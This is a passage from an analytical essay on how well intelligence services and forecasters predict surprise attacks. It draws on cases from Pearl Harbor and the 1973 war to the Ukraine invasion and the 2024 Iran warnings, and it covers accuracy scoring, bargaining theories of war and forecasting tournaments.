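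Elazar's alarm may have been correct when he raised it. Sadat later said that he had planned to attack in May but put it off because of a coming summit between the United States and the Soviet Union. The alarm still counts as false for the weeks it covered, but if the ministers took it as proof that Sadat was bluffing, they learned the wrong lesson.

### Warnings that succeeded

In May 1967 Egypt closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli shipping. In an estimate reprinted in Jewish Virtual Library's *The Six-Day War*, CIA analysts wrote that Israel would feel compelled to go to war unless the United States and other powers reopened the strait. On 3 June, CIA's *The Current Focus of the Near East Crisis* (1967) described a rapidly growing belief in Israel that it must very soon either strike or get absolutely firm guarantees from the West. Israel attacked on 5 June.

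This was a good warning, which came two days ahead and gave a time window that outsiders could understand. It was also an easier problem than those of 1941 or 1973, because the attacker was a friendly government that openly discussed its fears with American officials and had a plain motive for acting soon. The analysts also hedged by allowing that Israel might accept guarantees.

The most famous success came in the middle of a war. In the spring of 1942 American codebreakers in Hawaii could read only a small part of the Japanese naval code, according to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025), but they worked out that "AF", the Japanese name for the target of a planned attack, was Midway Island. To check, the Americans had the garrison report by unencrypted radio that its water plant had broken down, and soon read a Japanese message that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz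 set an ambush, and his aircraft sank four Japanese carriers. Because Japan was already at war, the codebreakers had to predict only where and when it would strike next, not whether it would go to war.

Successes are probably more common than the public record suggests. Cynthia Grabo pointed out in *Warning Intelligence* that they often go unnoticed even inside the government, because nobody can prove that a forecast averted a disaster. In July 1961 Britain sent troops to Kuwait after Iraq claimed the country, and Iraq did not invade, so the warning could have been a success or a false alarm.

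Some analysts conclude that nobody can score their work. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, collected several of their objections. One was that policymakers need warnings early enough to prepare, before analysts can be confident, so those warnings will be less accurate. This is a good argument for issuing warnings at low probabilities, but a large enough set of 20% warnings can still be checked to see whether about 20% came true. *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* also argues that scoring is more feasible than most people in the field assume.

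### Canada's scorecard

The Canadian government's strategic analysis unit has scored the accuracy of its forecasts. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) covers reports that 15 analysts on the unit's Middle East and Africa team produced between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal drafts, the team gave most of its forecasts a probability from 0 to 10 out of 10, but it left these numbers out of the finished reports. Experts from outside the team then checked what had happened. The study analyzed the 1,514 forecasts that had both a number and a clear outcome.

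The results were very good. If a forecast above 50% counts as "yes" and anything else as "no", 94% were correct. The mean Brier score was 0.074, which Mandel and Barnes split into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the base rate. Discrimination is the improvement in that score from giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that didn't. Miscalibration is the penalty for giving probabilities that don't match how often events happen. Discrimination removed 76% of the uncertainty, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's older study.

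The analysts erred mostly by being too cautious. Events they gave a 75% chance happened closer to 90% of the time, and those they gave a 25% chance happened closer to 10% of the time. They were more underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes attribute this to accountability, since these analysts had to defend each judgment to managers and sceptical readers, whereas Tetlock's experts were anonymous and tended towards overconfidence.

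Mandel and Barnes also showed that replacing each forecast probability with a more extreme one cut the typical gap between the probabilities and how often the events happened from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This correction would be dangerous for forecasts of war because it changes 10% to 0%. One forecast they quote gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. The correction improves average accuracy over many topics, but ministers who received the corrected forecast would read that an attack was impossible.

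Mandel and Barnes do not break down the 1,514 forecasts by subject. The public dataset, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2026), records each forecast's difficulty, importance and time window but not its topic, so the number that concern the outbreak of war is unknown. Few attacks between states occurred in those regions and years. Ethiopia's invasion of Somalia in 2006 and NATO's bombing of Libya in 2011 are among the clearest. If the analysts had missed ten such attacks, their score of 94% would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

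The uncertainty term of 0.240 also shows that the forecast events were far more common than strikes, since it means they happened either 40% or 60% of the time. On the crisis weeks used earlier, a score of 0.074 would be worse than always saying "no".

Replying in *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) suspected that the questions were easy. More than half of the forecasts had near-perfect Brier scores of 0 or 0.01, and 96% looked less than a year ahead, whereas Tetlock's worst results had come from forecasts several years ahead. The experts also already knew the outcomes when they rated the questions' difficulty. Tetlock and Mellers added that the Brier score treats overestimates and underestimates alike, though an analyst whose only mistake was missing a world war would get little praise.

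Mandel and Barnes tried to answer the charge that easy topics explained the result in a second study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), which covered 3,622 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely". Headline judgments were as accurate as the rest of each report, and near-certain forecasts, which should have been the easy ones, separated events from non-events no better than the less certain ones. This is decent evidence that easy topics don't explain the whole result. But 1,609 of the forecasts were too vague to translate into numbers, and accurate headline judgments about alliances or elections are weak evidence of accuracy about air raids. Mandel and Irwin's *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021) reviewed about a decade of this work and found the same accuracy and the same underconfidence. It also found that much of the accuracy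 disappears when readers interpret the verbal terms for themselves, the problem Kent had discovered over Yugoslavia.

### Why the evidence misleads

An army that is ready to attack looks much the same whether or not its leaders intend to. In May 1973, US analysts wrote that Sadat's threats were consistent with both preparations for war and an effort to stimulate diplomacy. By Bayes' rule, a sign that is equally common before an attack and before a bluff doesn't change the odds of an attack, even if it looks alarming. Thousands of photographs of the same tanks don't change them either. A more useful sign is one that a bluffing government would avoid because it is too expensive or because nobody outside would notice it.

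Attackers can also make their preparations harder to interpret. According to Copple, Egypt had held exercises near the Suez Canal every year since the late 1960s, so Israeli analysts had come to expect a surge of troops. About a week before the 1973 war, Egypt announced a call-up of reservists for the exercise, then publicly released 20,000 of them. Egypt needed only to create enough doubt to delay Israel's mobilization, which took at least two days.

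Analysts can then interpret ambiguous evidence to fit a fixed belief. Israeli officers believed that Egypt would not go to war until it could counter Israel's air force and strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. They called this belief "the conception". Egypt's leaders do seem to have thought this way until about the end of 1972. Then Sadat decided on a limited war, in which Egypt would cross the canal under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles and force a negotiation. Israeli intelligence kept watching Egyptian airfields for signs of a bombing campaign that Egypt had no plan to launch.

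Nizamis lists the evidence that Israeli intelligence explained away because of the conception, including a personal warning from King Hussein of Jordan and the departure of Soviet advisers. The error spread to Washington, where analysts hesitated to contradict Israel about its own security. In a document published by the National Security Archive, Ray Cline, the State Department's intelligence chief, said that the analysts had been "brainwashed by the Israelis, who brainwashed themselves". Agreement between two services may therefore reflect only one independent judgment.

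Organisational rules kept some dissent out of finished assessments. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*, an intern at the US National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, believed in September 1973 that war was imminent, and colleagues gradually agreed. The agency had no authority to issue finished assessments, and CIA officers were sceptical when the intern briefed them on 4 October.

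Nizamis argues that the shock of 1973 then pushed Israel into the opposite error of treating every major threat as existential, and he blames this for what he considers the exaggerated fear of Iran behind the attack of February 2026. The argument is speculative, since his account of 2026 rests on early reporting and mostly concerns what the attackers expected to happen afterwards. But Tetlock and Mellers describe the same tendency in intelligence services generally. After a public failure, the easiest response is to avoid repeating the last mistake, which changes how readily a service raises an alarm but doesn't make it better at telling real threats from false ones.

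### Can services stop missing attacks?

Suppose a service follows the same 100 crisis weeks as before, with strikes in four of them. If its analysts warn only on strong evidence, which appears before half of strikes and in 5% of quiet weeks, they catch two of the four strikes and raise about five false alarms. If they accept weaker evidence, they warn before 90% of strikes but also in 30% of quiet weeks. They then catch between three and four strikes and raise about 29 false alarms. Each additional strike caught brings about 15 more false alarms. An army that depends on reservists, as Israel's does, could not mobilize that often.

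Betts argued from dilemmas like this that intelligence failures are inevitable. The usual reforms, such as assuming the worst, appointing a devil's advocate or merging agencies, each create new problems or take time that leaders don't have. He also placed most of the blame on leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. Israel's record fits his pessimism. An official commission recommended more room for dissent after the 1973 war, yet in 2023 Israeli officers dismissed a captured Hamas plan for that October's attack because they thought it was beyond the group's ability.

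Betts recounts in a footnote that a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950 supposedly boasted of denying every year that war would break out. "I was only wrong twice," he said. The story may be invented, but two errors in 48 annual forecasts would make him 96% accurate, the same as the forecaster who said "never" in every crisis week.

Erik Dahl, a former US Navy intelligence officer, disagreed with part of this in his book *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He argued that services can prevent surprise when they have precise tactical warning and leaders are receptive to it. A congressional inquiry found that someone should have recognised Pearl Harbor as a likely target, according to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*. Dahl thinks the inquiry, like most historians, overrated the evidence. General warnings of war with Japan were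 plentiful in 1941, but nobody had specific information about Hawaii. Six months after the attack, codebreakers gave Nimitz specific information about Midway, and he acted on it.

The comparison is persuasive, although an Air University Press review of *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* found Dahl's other cases thinner and noted that he examined the 1973 war only from the American side. Seen from Israel, that war is a harder test of his theory. The night before the attack, Ashraf Marwan, a well-placed Egyptian informant, told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin the next day. The warning was specific, and by then the government took it seriously, but it left only about ten hours for a mobilization that needed 48.

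The two arguments also conflict less than they seem to. Dahl's conditions describe what a successful warning requires, and Betts gives reasons why a service can't count on meeting them. Leaders' receptiveness to warnings depends partly on what happened last time. Nimitz believed his codebreakers when the memory of Pearl Harbor was fresh, while Israeli leaders were less willing to listen to Elazar after the alert of spring 1973. Copple notes that in 2022 the French and German governments doubted American and British warnings about Ukraine that turned out to be right.

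### Could anyone have known the date?

Some political scientists have argued that predicting individual wars is impossible in principle. Their argument starts from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so two governments that agree on how a war would end should both prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. Suppose they dispute territory worth 100, the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning it all, and fighting would cost each side 15. The stronger side expects 60 − 15 = 45 from war and the weaker side 40 − 15 = 25. Any settlement that gives the stronger side between 45 and 75 leaves both better off than fighting.

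Private information can remove that range. If the stronger side has a secret weapon and knows that its chance of winning is 95%, it will want at least 80. The weaker side still believes in 60% and will offer at most 75, so they fight. In general, a dispute of this kind leads to war when

attacker's estimate of its chance of winning − defender's estimate of the same chance > combined cost of war, as a share of the stakes

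The stronger side could prove its strength by revealing its weapon, but then the enemy could prepare for it. It could announce that it is strong, but a weak government would say the same, so the enemy has no reason to believe it. Fearon called these motives to hide strength or bluff "incentives to misrepresent." He also described how war can start when neither side is hiding anything, because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain once the balance of power shifts.

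Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that researchers can identify the disputes in which war is possible but not the ones that will end in it. The error term is the part of an outcome that the variables in a statistical model leave unexplained. If an outside observer could see that one side was strong and determined, its opponent could see it too and would offer better terms, avoiding war. The facts that cause war are therefore the ones the opponent could not see, and an observer with the same information will not see them either.

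This theory would explain why public military moves have been no better a sign of escalation than words, since opponents see mobilizations and adjust to them. It also explains why published analysis helps so little with timing.

An intelligence service can still see an attack coming, because Gartzke assumes that the observer knows no more than the opponent does, and a spy inside the attacker's government knows more. Some attacks also don't depend on a misjudgment of strength. Sadat expected to lose militarily in 1973 and attacked for diplomatic reasons. Israel attacked in 1967 because it believed its position would soon get worse. That motive is closer to Fearon's second route, and the CIA could identify it easily.

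The theory also addresses only whether a war will start, not when. To predict the timing, it matters whether anyone already knows the date. Before several attacks, the attackers had set the date days or weeks ahead and kept it secret. Japan's carriers sailed for Hawaii on 26 November 1941 and received their final order on 2 December, five days before the raid. Sadat and Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, settled on 6 October several weeks ahead. A service with good enough access could have learned those dates, and Marwan did pass on the October date.

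At other times a date would have been worthless, because leaders cancelled or postponed the attack.

| Planned date | Attacker and target | Why it didn't happen then | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 1939 | Germany, Poland | Hitler stopped it the evening before, after Britain signed an alliance with Poland and Italy declined to fight | Attack on 1 September |
| 12 November 1939 | Germany, France and the Low Countries | Bad weather and doubts about the plan; about 29 postponements | Attack on 10 May 1940 |
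| May 1973 | Egypt, Israel | The coming US–Soviet summit, by Sadat's later account | Attack on 6 October |
| 20 June 2019 | US, Iran | Trump called it off, by his account ten minutes before the strike | No US strike on Iranian territory until June 2025 |

The last case is the strongest evidence for unpredictability. Trump said that he changed his mind on hearing that about 150 people would die, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. An Iranian spy with complete access to the White House that evening could have accurately reported that a strike was almost certain, and it still would not have happened. US diplomats in Cairo suspected in 1973 that Sadat was similarly hard to predict. He was telling visitors that he would attack in June or July, but the State Department's *Telegram From the U.S. Interests Section in Cairo* said that he had "no clear idea of what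 he is going to do".

Even after leaders have decided to attack, the date can depend on things nobody controls. General Dan Caine, the senior US military officer, said the force that seized Maduro in January 2026 had been ready since early December and then waited for the right conditions, including the weather. A source inside the operation could have told a forecaster before Christmas that a raid was likely, but not which night it would happen.

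When an attack is repeatedly postponed, officials can stop trusting even an excellent source. From the autumn of 1939, Hans Oster, an officer in German military intelligence who opposed Hitler, told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin, Gijsbertus Sas, each date that Hitler set for the attack in the west. As the dates passed without an attack, many of Sas's superiors in The Hague stopped trusting him. On the evening of 9 May 1940, Oster correctly told Sas that the invasion would begin the next morning.

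## Should a government's public warning of an attack be believed?

Hans Oster secretly gave the Dutch dates for the German attack. Before Russia's full invasion of Ukraine, the United States and Britain took the much rarer step of publishing their intelligence while Russia could still call off the attack. A published warning is often the only intelligence outsiders can judge. It is also an act of policy, because the government issuing it usually wants to influence someone.

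### The plan that Washington published

*Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, gives the fullest account of the American side. American agencies first feared an invasion in April 2021, when Russian forces gathered near Ukraine's border. Russia then announced a withdrawal, and the alarm faded. Most of the soldiers returned to their bases, but The Intercept (2022) reported that some troops and equipment stayed behind, which would make a later mobilization quicker. By early November, 90,000 Russian troops were near the border again, according to OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022).

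In mid-October President Biden's advisers showed him evidence from intercepted messages, human sources and satellites. They expected Russia to attack on several fronts in winter, when frozen ground favours tanks, take Kyiv within days and replace President Zelensky's government. Some officials still thought Russia's military build-up was only meant to intimidate.

Washington told other governments before it told the public. At the G20 summit in Rome at the end of October, Biden shared some of the intelligence with the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy, and only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. In early November the CIA's director, William Burns, went to Moscow to warn Putin of the consequences. Burns later recalled leaving with the belief that Putin had already decided to attack. But in December the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that Putin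 had not yet decided, according to *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024). Burns's recollection comes from an oral history that Politico published a year into the war, and Drezner cautioned in *What I Learned about how the U.S. Handled the Run-Up* that some commentary in oral histories is always self-serving.

Biden then decided to declassify part of the intelligence to rally allies and to discredit in advance any pretext Russia might invent. A team from several agencies chose what it wanted to release, and intelligence officers cleared whatever would not expose their sources or methods. On 3 December the White House gave The Washington Post a declassified document and satellite photographs pointing to an offensive in early 2022 with up to 175,000 troops. Marginal Revolution later used the resulting article to embarrass the regional specialists.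 The article's two reporters had done better than these scholars because the government had given them the forecast.

In January officials also announced that Russia had sent operatives to stage an attack on its own side in eastern Ukraine. On 3 February they said Russia planned a fake video of atrocities, with actors playing mourners. Burns privately told Zelensky on 12 January that Russian troops would drive south from Belarus and try to seize Hostomel airport, near Kyiv, and they did both on the first day of the war.

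### The date that passed

On 10 February the agencies told the White House to expect the attack around the 16th or 17th, and Biden gave allies the 16th as the date. On the 11th Sullivan told Americans to leave Ukraine because an invasion could begin "any day now". No attack came on the 16th. Russia claimed to be pulling units back, and American officials replied that it had added perhaps 7,000 troops.

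In his next warning, on 18 February, Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade. He said he had reason to believe that the attack would come within days and might include Kyiv (Michigan Public, 2022). The agencies then found that Putin had ordered the invasion for about the 22nd. That evening American officials gave Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, details of the units, targets and order of attack. The invasion began at 4 a.m. on the 24th.

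Biden's warning therefore passes the seven-day test by a day. Sullivan's fails because the attack came 13 days later, and the predicted date of 16 February was eight days too early. Gustafson and colleagues report that officials had earlier considered 20 January a likely date. The disclosure of 3 December was correct 83 days ahead, but it gave a window of a whole season.

One explanation for the missed dates is that Moscow had not fixed a date in advance. American analysts expected Putin to decide at the last minute, and Gustafson and colleagues think the analysts were right. Moscow also kept its plans from the field commanders who would carry them out, so listening to the units on the border revealed little about timing. Estonia's foreign intelligence service handled this uncertainty well. It wrote that Russian forces would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February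 and would then need only a political decision.

Jones prefers another explanation, that the disclosures delayed the attack by creating distrust in Moscow and forcing the Russians to rework their plans. Secretary of State Antony Blinken was also convinced that publicity had delayed the invasion. That is possible, but the evidence comes mainly from the officials who made the disclosures and from intercepts in which Russian officers worried about leaks. Neither source shows that Putin changed the date because of the disclosures.

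After the missed date, American officials gave vaguer date ranges and then stopped naming dates. This protected them from further embarrassment but made their warnings harder to check.

### Why Paris, Berlin and Kyiv doubted it

American credibility had not recovered from 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. Blinken raised the problem himself at the UN Security Council on 17 February, acknowledging that earlier intelligence had sometimes been wrong.

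The Americans also withheld their best evidence to protect their sources. In mid-November Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed NATO's ambassadors in Brussels. Britain, Canada and the Baltic states agreed with her, but French and German officials doubted that the troops in place could occupy Ukraine, and several allies asked for proof. Washington supplied some but kept back much of its raw intelligence, and allies who saw only its conclusions couldn't tell how strong the evidence behind them was.

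The main objection was that an invasion would be irrational. French military intelligence followed the build-up closely but judged that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. Gustafson and colleagues call this mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that an opponent reasons as you do. Most scholars and think tanks had made the same argument. NATO allies' intelligence persuaded the French service only on the evening before the attack. Bruno Kahl, who led Germany's foreign intelligence service, reportedly told Burns that there would be no invasion. He was in Kyiv for talks when the invasion began.

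Kyiv had an extra reason to play down the danger. Zelensky feared that talk of war would drive people out of the country and wreck the economy, and that a full mobilization would let Putin claim provocation. In January he told Biden to "calm down the messaging". He might have said the same if he privately thought war quite likely, so his public denials are weak evidence of what he believed. However, an adviser close to him did think until the last moment that Putin was bluffing.

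Ukraine's military intelligence, by contrast, largely agreed with the Americans, and its chief said publicly in November that Russia would attack in January or February. But Ukrainian commanders expected the main attack in the Donbas and thought the forces north of Kyiv were a diversion. When the invasion began, Russian troops north of Kyiv outnumbered the defenders there by 12 to 1.

It was reasonable to doubt the warning, but not to dismiss it. Suppose a European official started from the usual 20% chance that a crisis which opens without violence will escalate. If Washington would issue such a detailed warning before 80% of real invasions and during 20% of bluffs, the warning multiplies the odds by four and raises the chance to 50%. An official who trusted American intelligence much less, and thought the warning only twice as likely before a real invasion, would still have put the chance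 at 33%. After a month of briefings, NATO reached a compromise that suited such odds. The allies still disagreed about the intelligence but agreed to start planning in case it was right.

### Right about the attack, wrong about the war

The services that foresaw the invasion badly misjudged the fighting. American officials expected Kyiv to fall quickly, and the secretary of Ukraine's security council recalled hearing that Russia would conquer the country in four or five days. One American estimate was that 5,000 to 25,000 Ukrainian troops and 3,000 to 10,000 Russian troops would die. Washington reportedly offered to evacuate Zelensky. Kyiv held, and by August 2023 American officials privately estimated Russian casualties at about 300,000, including 120,000 dead.

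Intelligence from inside the Kremlin could reveal what Russia planned, but not how well its army would fight or how hard Ukrainians would resist. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, then head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency, admitted that he had been wrong to question Ukraine's will to fight. Gustafson and colleagues suspect that the Afghan government's sudden collapse in 2021 had made analysts reluctant to be optimistic, and note that the US government seemed to know more about Russia than about Ukraine.

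The French and American errors were connected. The French correctly expected the war to be ruinously expensive, and concluded that Russia would not start it. The Americans shared Putin's belief that it would be quick, which made an invasion look more sensible than it was. An accurate forecast of the war was therefore a reason to doubt the attack, so a government that has correctly warned of an attack has not earned the same trust for its forecast of the fighting.

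### Warnings about Iran and India

Other governments' warnings have covered much shorter periods. The table lists eight warnings, from four crises, that another state was about to attack. It leaves out the December 2021 disclosure, which covered a period of months.

| Date | Who warned of what | Expected timing | Attack came | Within its window? | Within seven days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2022 | US, of Russia attacking Ukraine | "Any day now" | 13 days later | None given | No |
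| 18 February 2022 | US, of the same | Within days | 6 days later | Yes | Yes |
| 12 April 2024 | US, of Iran attacking Israel | "Sooner than later" | 1 day later | None given | Yes |
| 4 August 2024 | US, of Iran attacking Israel | As early as 24–48 hours | 58 days later | No | No |
| 12 August 2024 | US, of the same | That week | 50 days later | No | No |
| 1 October 2024 | US, of the same | Imminent | Hours later | None given | Yes |
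| 28 April 2025 | Pakistan's defence minister, of India attacking Pakistan | "Imminent" | 9 days later | None given | No |
| 30 April 2025 | Pakistan's information minister, of the same | 24–36 hours | 7 days later | No | Just |

Four of the eight warnings pass the seven-day test, but of the four that gave a window, only one was followed by an attack within it. These figures are not estimates of precision. The table includes only warnings that were eventually followed by an attack, which makes warnings look more reliable than they are. It omits, for example, a case from November 2022, when American officials said that Saudi Arabia had shared intelligence about an imminent Iranian attack on the kingdom and no attack came. Several of the warnings also concern the same attack, so they are not separate tests.

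The April 2024 warning was easier to get right because Iran had publicly promised to retaliate for an Israeli strike on its consular compound in Damascus, and preparing almost 350 drones and missiles is hard to hide.

In August, after assassinations in Tehran and Beirut, Iran had again promised revenge. Axios' *Blinken told G7 Iran and Hezbollah could attack Israel* (2024) reports that Blinken told the foreign ministers of the G7, a group of rich democracies, on a call that an attack could start within 24 to 48 hours. He said he didn't know its exact timing or form. Because he said only that an attack "could" start, the warning wasn't strictly wrong, but ministers who acted on it would have been on alert for eight weeks.

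Eight days later the White House endorsed an Israeli assessment. Its national security spokesman, John Kirby, again used the word "could", according to PBS's *White House says Iran could launch retaliatory strike on Israel this week* (2024). Axios' *White House* (2024) was firmer, reporting that an attack that week was increasingly likely and that Iran had taken significant preparatory steps with its missiles and drones. By 23 August, Kirby was saying only that Iran was prepared to act if it chose to, according to Iran International's *Iran still prepared to attack Israel, White House says* (2024). The predicted window had grown from two days to a week and then disappeared, much as the dates for Ukraine had.

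Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Blinken had also warned about, fired hundreds of rockets at Israel on 25 August. Iran fired missiles at Israel on 1 October, a few days after Israel killed Hezbollah's leader. Iran's attack was partly retaliation for the July deaths, but also for events that nobody could have known about in early August.

Pakistan's warnings show how much a score depends on the time window. After gunmen killed tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir in April 2025, Pakistan's information minister, Attaullah Tarar, announced "credible intelligence" of an Indian attack within 24 to 36 hours (Press Information Department, 2025). India struck on 7 May, almost exactly a week later. Tarar's warning just passes the seven-day test, although the attack came more than five days after his deadline. Perepechko's *Pakistan says India wants to launch military action* reports that the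 defence minister had told Reuters two days before Tarar spoke that an attack was "imminent". That vaguer warning fails the test because it came more than seven days before the strike.

Tarar may still have had good information. According to *Pakistan accuses India of planning 'military strike' soon* (Mehta and Ford, 2025), India's prime minister had reportedly just given the armed forces "operational freedom" to respond, so India may have decided to strike before it chose a date. But Tarar also had reasons to give the warning regardless of what he knew. In the same statement, he offered an independent investigation, threatened retaliation and told other countries that India would be to blame for any escalation.

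### Forecast, deterrent or threat

A government that warns of another state's attack often hopes that the warning will keep the attack from happening as predicted. Blinken arranged the G7 call so that allies would press Iran to limit its response. The State Department's spokesman said that the United States was publishing intelligence about Ukraine to dissuade Russia. Ofek Riemer and Daniel Sobelman, whose work Jones discusses, call the deliberate release of intelligence to influence an opponent "coercive disclosure".

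That purpose gives officials a reason to speak earlier and more firmly than the evidence justifies. After the invasion, one American official said of such releases, "It doesn't have to be solid intelligence when we talk about it." The official explained that getting ahead of Putin mattered more. Gustafson and colleagues warn that publishing claims held with low or medium confidence could lose the trust that the accurate warnings had earned. Public warnings seldom include a confidence level or a probability, so readers usually can't tell how confident officials are in a claim.

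A government's public statements are a different kind of evidence when it controls the attack. Before Israel struck Iran on 13 June 2025, the useful public signals came from its ally, the United States, which began withdrawing some embassy staff from Iraq on 11 June. The next day President Trump said that an Israeli attack could very well happen, though he declined to call it imminent.

A week later the question was whether Trump would join in. On 19 June the White House announced that he would decide within two weeks, and American bombers struck two days later. The announcement was literally accurate, since two weeks was only an upper limit, like the deadline he gave Iran in February 2026, but it misled anyone who expected two weeks without an American attack. A leader's deadline is a threat and sometimes also hides plans to attack sooner, so it makes sense to prepare for the earliest date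 it allows.

A government's warning that one foreign country will attack another is more believable if the government also takes steps it would otherwise avoid. In February 2022, for example, the United States told its citizens to leave Ukraine and sent 2,000 more troops to Germany and Poland. A warning is also more believable if outsiders can check its details. Commercial satellite pictures confirmed the Russian military build-up, although they could not show whether Putin meant to invade.

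### Averted attack or false alarm?

When no attack follows a warning, the government that issued it can say that the warning worked. Sometimes this will be true, and a simple tally can't show when. Suppose that an attack really was planned in a share p of the cases a government warns about, and that publication stops or postpones a share d of those attacks. Then:

share of warnings followed by an attack in the window = p × (1 − d)

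If a government is right about an adversary's plans 80% of the time and its warnings disrupt half of the planned attacks, attacks will follow 40% of its warnings. A government that is right 40% of the time and whose warnings disrupt nothing will have the same record. If a government with this record says that its warnings averted every attack that didn't happen, it is claiming that publicity disrupts 60% of planned attacks. That is hard to believe, because the most extensive disclosure campaign on record did not stop the invasion of Ukraine.

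The best evidence about a single case is the attacker's own records, such as the German ones that show Hitler calling off the first date for the attack on Poland. Until such records are available, the next best evidence is that the suspected attacker made a preparation that a bluffing government would have little reason to make, then reversed it soon after the warning. Stocking blood near the front is a good example of such a preparation, because blood spoils and does little to impress an enemy unless someone notices it. Russia moved blood supplies to the border in January 2022 and did not withdraw them after American officials publicized the move.

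A warning also can't be credited with stopping an attack if something else better explains the reversal. In mid-August 2024 Reuters quoted Iranian officials as saying that Iran might hold back, and reports tied this to a ceasefire deal in Gaza. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, August 14, 2024* (2024) suspected that Iran was spreading the story to divide Israel from the United States, and noted that "hold off" could mean cancelling or postponing. Iran may also have feared the American forces arriving in the region, or may never have settled on a date. The warnings of early August could have been correct about a plan that Iran then shelved, but no public evidence shows that they led Iran to shelve it.

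A later attack that follows the plan a government described can support the claim that an earlier one was only delayed. The route through Belarus and the assault on Hostomel matched what Burns had told Zelensky six weeks before, so the Americans clearly knew of a real plan. That makes a postponement in mid-February more plausible but doesn't show what caused it.

Researchers could compare the warnings an intelligence service published with secret ones that were similar in subject, timing and confidence. If attacks followed the secret warnings more often, the difference would be an estimate of how many attacks publicity had disrupted. Canada's scored forecasts show that a service can keep the necessary records, but no government has released matched sets of published and secret warnings.

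Even a visible retreat can be misleading. Most Russian troops left the Ukrainian border in spring 2021, Biden met Putin in Geneva that June, and the White House believed it had defused the crisis. If Russia had never invaded, people might now see the episode as an attack that diplomacy prevented. But Russia left equipment behind, which fits the explanation that it had only postponed its decision and kept the means to return quickly.

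## How accurate are forecasting tournaments and crowds?

Officials who warned of attacks on Ukraine, Israel and Pakistan seldom gave a probability. Forecasting tournaments require entrants to give one for an event with a written definition and a closing date, and the organisers score it afterwards. Most entrants are unpaid and rely on public information. The best-known public sites are Metaculus and Good Judgment Open. For questions about a war, each site combines the forecasts of dozens or hundreds of people into one figure.

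### From many forecasts to one

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to average them. If five people put the chance of a strike at 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 90%, the average is 48%. Many forecasting sites prefer the median, the middle forecast, which is 40% here and would stay there if the highest forecast rose from 90% to 99%. Sites also tend to give recent forecasts more weight, because a forecast last updated in January does not reflect what happened in February.

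Organisers can also give more weight to forecasters with good records. On 18 February 2022, Metaculus's median forecast for a Russian invasion of new Ukrainian territory that year was 79%, but the version weighted towards its most accurate forecasters was 65%. Russia did invade, so the plain median was more accurate. One question isn't enough to show which method is better, but people who forecast elections and technology well may not be as good at forecasting wars.

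The last common step is to push the average away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. One formula is:

adjusted probability = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. This adjustment makes sense when forecasters know different things. Suppose five forecasters start at 50%, and each then learns a separate fact that justifies moving to 70%. Someone who knew all five facts would be about 99% sure, so the average of 70% is far too cautious. But if all five read the same newspaper report, 70% is already right.

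People who forecast strikes from public information mostly read the same reports, which is a reason to extremize their combined forecast only slightly. Extremizing also makes a wrong forecast worse. In December 2021 the Metaculus crowd gave a Russian invasion a 35% chance, which the formula would have cut to 22%.

### The US government's tournament

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from a tournament sponsored by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, as part of a programme that ran from 2010 to 2015. Research groups competed to beat the combined forecast of a control group. According to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, Philip Tetlock's entry, the Good Judgment Project, put its most accurate forecasters, the superforecasters, into teams. It then combined their forecasts with an algorithm that gave more weight to people with better records and moved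 the result closer to 0% or 100%.

The Good Judgment Project won the tournament easily, beating the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015). These margins cover every topic in the tournament, from elections and exchange rates to border clashes, so they don't show how much of an advantage, if any, the project had on questions about conflict.

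The company that grew out of the project claims on its track-record page, as copied on Longterm Wiki, that 100 superforecasters beat systems that combined machine learning with forecasts from more than 1,000 people. It sells forecasts, so it has an interest in choosing flattering comparisons.

In January 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, collected forecasts from 508 people on 71 questions about the coming year, including whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The average forecast was more accurate than 84% of the individuals, about as good as the typical superforecaster. A more elaborate formula for combining the forecasts raised that only to 85%. Combining the forecasts of just the 12 superforecasters who took part beat 97%, so the choice of people mattered much more than the formula.

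Prediction markets did better still, beating all but two of the participants on the 61 questions that had a market price. But the participants had agreed to spend at most five minutes on each question, while traders could take as long as they liked.

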